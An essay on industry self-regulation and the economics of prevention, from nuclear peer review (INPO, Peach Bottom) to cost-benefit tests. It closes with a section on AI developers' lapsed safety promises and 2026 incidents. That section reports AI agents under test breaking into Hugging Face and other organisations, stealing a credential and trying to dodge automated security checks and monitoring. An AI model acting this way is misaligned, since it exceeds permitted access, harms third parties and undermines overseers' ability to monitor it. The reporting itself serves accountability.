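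President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) later examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

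### Why competitors would police one another

The Three Mile Island accident also damaged companies that had no part in it. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Most American plants kept running, but their owners feared that another accident would close them. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that this sense of a shared fate transformed the industry. Officials told him that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "independent barony".

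The Fukushima accident later showed that the fear was reasonable. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had shut down, including those run by companies with no part in TEPCO's decisions, and Germany had decided to close all of its reactors.

In 2010, 26 companies ran 104 American reactors, an average of four each. If every reactor were equally likely to have an accident that shut down the whole industry, 96 per cent of an average company's risk of such a shutdown would come from reactors it did not run. Spending on its own plants could remove at most the other 4 per cent. INPO's budget that year was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor, which was a low price for some influence over other companies' reactors.

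### An inspection and the meeting afterwards

INPO visits each site about every two years. According to the oil spill commission, a team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watch maintenance, talk to staff and observe operators handling emergencies in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two.

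INPO wants its inspectors to judge how well people run a plant, not just whether they obey the rules, so it doesn't use a checklist. It matches the industry's salaries to attract experts who can make these judgements. It also evaluates and accredits the companies' training programmes. When a team learns something that other plants could use, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant. Dunn's warning would have had a much better chance of reaching the operators at Three Mile Island through such a system.

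INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the closed session as a forced ranking from best to worst. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of the 66 sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent, or perhaps seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4.

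Grades also affect the cost of insurance. The owners insure their plants against damage and lost output through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff can see the grades, and it charges well-rated sites lower premiums. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

### Peach Bottom

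Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance there was declining and told the chief executive. INPO sent the next team early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". Pate described these events in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

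Sharing reports of mistakes does little good at a plant whose managers don't use them. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them.

In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by operators and criticised the operators' complacency. That October INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

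Neither the NRC's staff nor INPO's inspectors had found this. In late 1986 the company had placed six General Electric engineers on the shifts to improve the operators' conduct. According to Pate, the engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. In later interviews, people who had worked there described video games, rubber-band fights and one time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

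The executives blamed the operators, but Pate and a panel from other companies blamed headquarters. Philadelphia Electric at first refused to let INPO see its interviews. The NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the executives, and his spokesman called it the strongest rebuke he had heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The shutdown also threatened the company's profits, because the state's consumer advocate and staff at the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) objected to charging customers for the extra cost of replacement electricity.

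In his letter to the board, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts but that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable, and he asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February, 23 days after the date of the letter. NRC staff later proposed penalties for the members of the operating shifts as well as for the company (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The plant did not restart until 1989.

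According to Pate's own chronology, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping. The oil spill commission writes instead that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, and treats the case as the one that established INPO's power. Philadelphia Electric kept operating the plant for more than a year after receiving a grade of 5, although the commission writes that this grade triggers a shutdown. INPO had correctly identified the weakness in management 27 months before the NRC acted, but it helped remove the executives only after the NRC had closed their plant.

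### Fewer shutdowns and more electricity

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports three measures of the industry's progress from Jim Ellis, INPO's president in 2010. A typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

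The decline in automatic shutdowns is the best evidence of improved safety. An automatic shutdown happens when instruments detect a dangerous condition and stop the reactor. Other equipment and people must then respond properly, which they failed to do at Three Mile Island. At seven shutdowns per reactor each year, a fleet of 104 reactors would have had more than 700 a year, enough to reveal a trend long before the number of meltdowns could.

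Higher output is weaker evidence of safety, because a plant also produces more electricity when it postpones an inspection. Davis-Besse postponed one, and INPO's regular visits did not reveal the hole in its reactor's lid.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operating company joined, leaving no similar American plants for comparison. Meanwhile, federal standards became increasingly strict between 1979 and 1985, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge the plants in detail. Operators were also gaining experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979.

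From the late 1990s, many states exposed power plants to market competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors affected by this reform and the mergers that followed increased their output by about 10 per cent, largely by spending less time shut down. Market reform cannot explain the earlier gains, which INPO and the NRC more plausibly caused. INPO's distinctive contribution was probably in training and shared reports, which companies had organised badly on their own, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

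### The world association

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 also persuaded nuclear companies in other countries that an accident at one could harm them all. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted peer review from INPO. WANO has more than 120 members operating over 430 reactors, with regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, according to its *our history*.

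Before Fukushima, WANO was weaker than INPO. A plant could go several years longer between reviews, and no single regulator or insurer backed the reviewers' advice. The reviewers concentrated on how staff operated a plant, and did not normally ask whether its designers had planned for a large enough flood. A team could have honestly given the operators at Fukushima Daiichi a favourable report without considering the height of the tsunami defences. After 2011 WANO reviewed plants more often and began to cover preparations for severe accidents and some aspects of design.

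### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it a few years later. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing accidents, reducing pollution and talking to their neighbours.

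Many chemical companies did not join, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which is impossible with INPO. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members in the United States were reducing their toxic releases more slowly than non-members. Members tended to pollute more to begin with, so comparing total emissions would be unfair to them, but this finding is about the rate of improvement, and dirtier plants often have more cheap reductions available. Later research that accounted for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not also found little evidence that the programme had reduced pollution.

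In those years the association did not require outside inspections and had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation and save money by ignoring its rules. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes related dangers, including that the worst companies may have the most to gain from joining. As Nash points out, companies can also get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining, so an association that makes strict demands may lose members. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme in Australia.

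The oil spill commission was more favourable, emphasising that at industry meetings executives from leading companies pressed others to comply. That pressure may have helped some companies, but it evidently didn't make members as a group improve faster than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The American association later began requiring outside certification.

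### When self-inspection works

A company has more to gain from neglecting safety when more companies share the losses. Suppose neglecting safety saves a company $1 million a year but adds $10 million to the industry's expected losses, which all companies share equally. In an industry of five companies, its share of the added losses would be $2 million, so it would lose $1 million overall. In an industry of 26, its share would be about $385,000, so it would gain about $615,000. In an industry of 200, it would gain $950,000.

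A shared reputation was therefore not enough, even for an industry as small as American nuclear power, and the companies also needed penalties. If inspectors discovered the neglect half the time, the penalty in an industry of 26 companies would have to exceed about $1.23 million. In general, the penalty must exceed (*s* − *L*/*n*)/*q*, where *s* is the saving, *L* the loss to the industry, *n* the number of companies and *q* the chance of discovery. When nobody inspects, as was the case when Responsible Care began, *q* is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough.

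The calculation treats a company as a single decision-maker concerned only with its own money. But a chief executive may care more about admitting to a rating of 4 in front of 25 rivals than about a somewhat higher insurance premium, which would make a small group even more effective. Embarrassment doesn't work on everyone, however. At Peach Bottom, the chief executive endured years of criticism from INPO without changing enough.

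Peer review also needs a regulator that can close a plant. David Victor, a policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board and has proposed a similar body for AI companies, told KPBS in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that nearly all successful self-regulation happened because government was ready to step in. The oil spill commission gives two examples of self-regulation failing without that readiness. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme, and four years later its chairman ended the scheme as "fundamentally flawed". When political opposition blocked government rules on toxic coal ash, American electricity companies promised to manage the ash themselves, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. By the same reasoning, if the NRC becomes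 less willing to close reactors, INPO's advice will have less influence.

INPO also had a less common advantage. Most of the companies that founded it sold electricity in territories where they had no rivals, so they gained little by keeping a good idea about pump maintenance secret. Oil companies compete for the same wells and use a wider range of equipment. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore drilling regulator in 2010, warned that they might be reluctant to let competitors' experts inspect it. The commission still recommended a safety institute for the industry, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied against stricter rules. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

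### Confidential grades

INPO shows its grades to company executives and the insurer but not to the public. It meets with the NRC four times a year and tells the agency if a plant has serious problems. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing such information.

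INPO defends secrecy on much the same grounds as NASA defends confidential pilot reports, and also argues that secrecy lets inspectors write more bluntly. Pate's letter was marked private and confidential, and few organisations would publish such a description of one of their own members.

But confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric candid. Its managers played down the problems in private meetings and resisted showing INPO their own evidence. They kept their jobs through three years of private warnings, but Austin resigned within weeks of a letter that soon became public. The board might have acted even if the letter had stayed private, since it had already read the letter and the plant was closed. Even so, the case suggests that inspectors should be able to tell people outside a company when its managers ignore their warnings.

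Secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out that its owner's competitors think it is badly run. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has said that some INPO inspections lacked rigour, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders can't settle these questions without the grades. Ellis said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them, but most of the evidence for such claims is in INPO's files.

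The NRC could test how well INPO's grades predict safety, and publish the result, without identifying any plant or releasing INPO's confidential reports. It could check whether plants with poor grades ten or more years ago went on to have more equipment failures, unplanned shutdowns and safety violations. The analysis would need to allow for the extra help and attention INPO gives those plants, which should reduce the difference. If, after that adjustment, plants graded 1 (the best grade) had nearly as many problems as plants graded 4, the grades would be a poor guide to safety.

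## How much prevention is worth paying for

Every preventive measure costs money that could have paid for something else, such as a hospital ward or safer roads, and some measures create dangers of their own. Researchers study the ignored warnings at NASA, at Fukushima and over the Potomac because disaster followed. Safety programmes that cost too much don't lead to accident reports, so we can't conclude from the disasters alone that more prevention is always better.

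### A test that depends on two uncertain numbers

By the usual economic test, a preventive measure pays if its expected savings over its whole life, discounted to today's money, exceed its cost. If *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *A* the loss the measure would avoid, *r* the discount rate and *T* the life of the measure in years, those savings are worth

*p* × *A* × [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ᵀ] / *r*

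The part after *A* is the value today of receiving $1 a year for *T* years. Later savings count for less because money left unspent today could earn a return elsewhere.

Suppose a city can strengthen a large school for $10 million. The work would last 75 years, and in a severe earthquake it would prevent $80 million of harm, including a money value for the lives saved. The table gives the present value of the savings.

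| Yearly chance of the earthquake | 2.2% discount rate | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $29.3 million | $23.8 million | $11.4 million |
| 1 in 200 | $14.6 million | $11.9 million | $5.7 million |
| 1 in 400 | $7.3 million | $5.9 million | $2.8 million |

If the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 200, the work on the school is worth doing at a discount rate of 3 per cent but a waste of money at 7 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 400, it isn't worth doing even at 3 per cent, and seismologists can easily disagree by that much. The discount rate is no easier to settle, because it partly reflects how much today's taxpayers think they owe to children who will use the school in 2090.

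### What the estimates for natural hazards measure

The best-known American estimates come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). It modelled future damage with and without each measure, counting deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, repairs, temporary housing and lost business, and usually assumed that a building lasts 75 years. The main results use a discount rate of 2.2 per cent, roughly the cost of borrowing after inflation, but the report also tested the 3 and 7 per cent that federal procedures then called for. For earthquakes, each dollar spent saved the following amounts.

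| Earthquake measure | 2.2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building to 2018 codes rather than to 1990 strength | $12 | $10 | $6 |
| Building new structures stronger than the 2015 codes | $4 | $3 | $2 |
| Federal grants, 1993–2016 | $3 | $2 | $1.30 |

The ratios fall less steeply than in the school example, partly because the researchers did not discount deaths and injuries. They counted a life saved in 75 years as much as one saved next year.

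Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from their starting points. The $12 figure compares modern buildings with ones about a third weaker. The $4 figure is for strengthening buildings beyond the modern code, which prevents less additional damage. It would be lower still if the researchers had not included extra strength only in places where it paid for itself.

Grants returned less per dollar than codes, probably because much of the money went to altering existing buildings, which usually costs more than designing new ones to be strong. But retrofits can be excellent value if owners choose cheap measures for vulnerable buildings. The institute's summary sheet, *Mitigation Saves* (2019), puts the return on leading earthquake retrofits for homes at $13 per dollar spent. The return also depends on location. For example, strapping down a television is worth the cost only in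 the California counties with the most dangerous shaking.

The National Institute of Building Sciences found that federal grants saved $6 per dollar across all hazards, compared with $4 in its 2005 study. The later study covered more agencies, assumed that buildings last 75 years rather than 50, and counted benefits the earlier one left out, such as keeping hospitals and fire stations open, so the increase doesn't show that the government had become better at choosing projects. Healy and Malhotra used a different method to get their $15 figure, comparing recorded damage with county spending.

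Some of the inputs are little better than informed guesses. The researchers estimated that making an existing house resistant to wildfire costs $72,000, which gave a return of about $2 per dollar spent. They added that the cost could be as low as $16,000, which might raise the return to $8.

A project with a high average return can also include wasteful spending. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a bridge saves $6 million, the second saves $1.5 million and the third saves $0.6 million. The whole project saves $2.70 per dollar spent, but the city would be $0.4 million better off if it stopped after the second million. More prevention is worth paying for until another dollar would save only a dollar.

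### Wildavsky's case for resilience

This kind of calculation requires identifying the hazard and estimating its probability. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people often could not do either. In *Searching for Safety*, he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

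Suppose a country faces 20 possible disasters, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next thirty years and each capable of causing $100 million of damage. Preventing any one of them would cost $10 million and save an expected $5 million, so none of the 20 programmes is worthwhile. But if the country could halve the damage from any of them by spending $30 million on engineers, spare equipment and savings, it would save an expected $50 million, ignoring discounting. This reserve would also help with a twenty-first disaster that nobody had thought of.

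Wildavsky also argued that people learn a technology's faults by using it. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts that he began the book with a choice between "trial and error" and "trial without error". If a regulator allows a new technology only after someone proves it harmless, nobody gains the experience of using it, and society keeps whatever older and perhaps more dangerous technology the new one would have replaced.

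Trial and error works only if people survive their errors, notice them, connect them to a cause and have time to make changes before the next one. Aviation meets these conditions fairly well, but a city beside a fault that ruptures every 500 years does not. Resilience also costs money, since someone must buy spare equipment during the quiet years, when budgets for it are as vulnerable as budgets for prevention.

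Wildavsky himself had accepted part of this. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that in a world where a slight error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many hazards are of this kind.

The Three Mile Island accident could support either side. Four days after it began, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it had refuted his argument and suggested that the growing fear of risk had more to do with people's perceptions than with the world around them. The accident was a survivable error, and the industry learned a great deal from it. But it was survivable partly because engineers had taken the expensive precaution of surrounding the reactor with a strong containment building.

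Wildavsky's argument is weak for a known hazard such as a California earthquake, because engineers know roughly what will happen and which buildings will fail. It is much stronger when applied to long lists of speculative dangers. Some measures help against both known and unexpected dangers. The portable pumps that American reactor operators bought after Fukushima would help whether a flood, a storm or something unexpected cut off the power.

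### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap. In 1997 a White House commission recommended that the FAA require every passenger to have a seat and a restraint. The agency considered a rule but withdrew it in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005). It agreed that infants are safer in child seats, and it encourages parents to use them. But it objected that families who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, which is much more dangerous.

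The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) found that child seats could have saved three infants in American airline accidents over 32 years, and none in the last 17. The agency therefore expected a rule requiring them to save at most one infant in the next decade. An extra ticket would raise the cost of a trip by 45 per cent for the average group travelling with an infant. The FAA assumed that a third of the families on trips under 500 miles would drive instead, as would smaller shares on longer trips. Over ten years, that would mean 11.3 million diverted trips and 6.4 billion miles of driving. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, a rate already reduced because parents drive more carefully with children on board, about 72 more people would die on the roads.

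The FAA assumed, but did not measure, how many families would drive, and this is the weak point. But the conclusion would hold even if the assumed number were far too high. On the agency's other figures, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if just 1 family in 500 switched to driving. The University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003) describes a study that put the threshold much higher, at 5 to 10 per cent of families. That study compared deaths only among young children, while the FAA counted everyone in the car. At the time, the FAA expected child seats to save five lives in ten years.

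The NTSB, which had long wanted the rule, was disappointed by the 2005 decision, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The federal highway safety agency supported the decision. The NTSB's recommendation would make more sense if airlines gave infants free or very cheap seats, since the danger comes from the price of the ticket.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Japan closed its reactors after Fukushima to prevent another accident, and power companies replaced the lost power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less energy in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

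In a summary of that work, Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with the accident's toll, citing an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their results held for the whole country, higher prices would probably have killed more people within four years than the accident. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but omits this comparison.

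Japan closed the reactors to prevent another accident, so the comparison with Fukushima doesn't settle whether closing them was right. The estimate implies roughly 340 deaths a year from higher prices. If another accident would also kill about 1,360 people, closing Japan's roughly 50 reactors would prevent more deaths than it caused only if each reactor had a yearly accident risk above about 1 in 200. That is 50 times the American benchmark for core damage.

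This calculation leaves out the cost of abandoned land and lost homes, which favours closure, and deaths from burning more coal and gas, which count against it. In the spring of 2011, when nobody could trust the regulator's past assurances, a temporary shutdown was easy to defend. The case for keeping reactors closed weakened with each winter, at least for those whose tsunami and earthquake defences had passed a proper check. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths from cold by helping poor households with their heating bills.

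### How far safety rules made reactors expensive

Safety rules that make a reactor too expensive to build can cause similar harm if a utility burns coal instead. American reactors did become far more expensive, and people still dispute how much the rules contributed.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that 72 per cent of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The think tank IFP cites this figure in arguing that growing regulation made plants steadily more burdensome to build. Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, describes one way this could happen: the NRC ordered design changes during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work. But he also blames the industry's many different designs.

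But not all indirect costs come from regulation, since a badly organised site also needs more supervisors. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite surveys in which workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials. They attribute about 30 per cent of the containment building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with the work. They acknowledge that safety also influenced some of the design changes they counted separately, so safety's full share could be higher.

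The regulator's share is smaller in a newer model. In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) compared two cost estimates for the same size of reactor entering service in 1987. Before interest, the estimates were $1.46 billion for a well-run project and $2.53 billion for a typical one. With interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. They attributed 40.6 per cent of it to design and management, 26.1 per cent to construction contractors, 22.2 per cent to the regulator and 11.2 per cent to equipment suppliers.

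The 22.2 per cent figure depends on assumptions about how competent each party was. More importantly, it doesn't measure the total cost of regulation. Both projects had to meet the rules of the 1980s, so any expense that the rules imposed on every plant is included in the $1.46 billion and cancels out in the comparison. The model shows that management mattered a great deal, since some companies built under the same rules for far less.

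These figures don't show whether the rules were worth their cost, and the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes the answer as unknown. It notes that some rules were prompted by accidents, such as a 1975 fire that burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

Suppose a set of rules halved a reactor's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and an accident would cost $200 billion. Over 60 years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the rules would be worth about $280 million per reactor. They would be worth paying for if they added $100 million to the reactor's price, but not if they added $1 billion. If the chance had started at 1 in 1,000, halving it would be worth $2.8 billion, and the rules would be worth paying for even at $1 billion.

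### Losses without a known upper limit

The test also assumes that the worst loss can be estimated. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, a 1 in 200 chance of causing $2 billion, a 1 in 400 chance of causing $4 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, so the total grows with every larger disaster included. If each doubling of the damage were instead a quarter as likely, the total would never exceed $20 million. Statisticians say the first hazard has a "fat tail". The two hazards differ most in their largest disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

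Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails follow naturally from ignorance. Even if a quantity follows a bell curve, people must estimate the curve's width from limited data. They have to allow for the curve being wider than it looks, which makes extreme outcomes more likely in their forecasts. More data reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

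Economists also usually assume that a dollar is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. In a common version of the model, halving everyone's consumption makes each remaining dollar four times as valuable, and that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, the probability of such extreme losses falls too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar. The expected loss becomes infinite, and so does the amount that society should apparently pay to avoid it. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

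Nobody would give up everything to reduce one small risk slightly. Nordhaus (2010) stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Another objection is that several hazards might have fat tails, and a society cannot spend an unlimited amount on each. If an analyst sets an upper limit on the loss, the answer becomes finite. In the example above, a limit of about $1 trillion gives an expected annual loss of $110 million, and a limit a thousand times higher gives $210 million. If people are strongly averse to risk, the choice of limit can matter far more.

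Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. The theorem is a poor guide to how much to spend, but his warning about the calculation is still valid. A single benefit-cost ratio is misleading if it depends mainly on where the analyst cuts off the worst cases, so the analyst should show how the ratio changes with the cutoff.

This problem hardly affects earthquakes, since the length of a fault limits the size of a rupture and a city has a limited number of buildings. It is much more serious for climate change, Weitzman's own example. Even there, an agency can compare two ways of preventing the same catastrophe without knowing how bad it would be. If one programme cuts the yearly chance by 1 in 10,000 for $50 million and another achieves the same cut for $200 million, the first is the better purchase however large the loss would be. The agency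 can't use this comparison to decide how much to spend in total.

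## What AI developers and governments did before and after the incidents of 2026

An AI company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost immediately, and a rival may overtake it. Even so, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, promised expensive precautions before any of their systems had caused a large incident. Two of the best-known promises had lapsed by the time the first large incident occurred.

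### Promises made before anything went wrong

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend even when the systems are more capable than their makers. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more closely with its other research.

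Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the company's 2023 capacity. If total capacity tripled every year, the team's share would fall from 20 per cent to 0.7 per cent in three years.

In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI founded by its former staff, removed its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised to publish safety plans and risk reports instead.

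Anthropic's argument is serious, because one company's pause does not remove a hazard that its rivals are also creating. But the exception applies when competitors are close together, which is also when each has the most reason to hurry.

Competition and the price of computing power explain both changes better than forgetting does. Leaders of both companies kept warning publicly about the dangers of AI, so they had not forgotten them. At NASA, budgets and launch dates were likewise a better explanation than forgetting.

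### What happened, and how long it took to come out

Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days and made it public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible (Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026)). It also told law enforcement and brought in outside specialists (ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

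Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed models under test reaching the open internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. The company later accepted that it could have responded sooner.

In September an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He thinks catching this activity could have prevented the July breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI had described the theft of a user's credential in August, but researchers said the probing went further. They found no evidence that the May activity itself led to a breach. That activity may have looked minor at the time, but the internal team's discovery two weeks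 later was harder to dismiss.

Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September.

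| Incident | When it began | When it was disclosed | Approximate delay | Who investigated or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Partly in August, more fully in September | Three to four months | OpenAI and outside researchers |
| Hugging Face breach | Weekend of 11 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Five to ten days | Both companies, outside specialists, METR and Redwood Research |
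| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | April | 30 July | Three months or more | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September | About three months | OpenAI |

Some delay is reasonable, because announcing a weakness before fixing it could help other attackers. That risk doesn't explain why the Australian government, which owned the affected system, had to wait about three months. Part of such a delay may pass before the company itself knows what happened. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned their agents were behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective found it.

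By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Researchers could estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's own review finds 100 incidents, and researchers working separately find 10, 8 of which are already on the company's list. The company has then probably found about 80 per cent of all incidents, so the total would be about 125. If only 4 of the 10 were on the list, the total would be about 250. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to find the most conspicuous incidents. The method also requires the company to let someone compare the lists.

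### Who examined the evidence

The most independent account of the July breach was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote it with a contractor for Redwood Research, another non-profit. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They concluded that the agents had tried to avoid automated security checks but had put less effort into hiding from people.

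A company normally holds most of the evidence about what its agents did, so an outside team that cannot compel it to hand over records has to rely on what the company agrees to show. Critics say companies have a conflict of interest when they manage the investigation and reporting of their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

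Outside reviewers have still found weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems, from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

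In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more permanent outside scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with evaluators from other organisations embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem while it was developing, which METR's investigators could not do in July. But if a company can end their access whenever it likes, the arrangement is no firmer than the promises both companies had already dropped.

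### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training. It also shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

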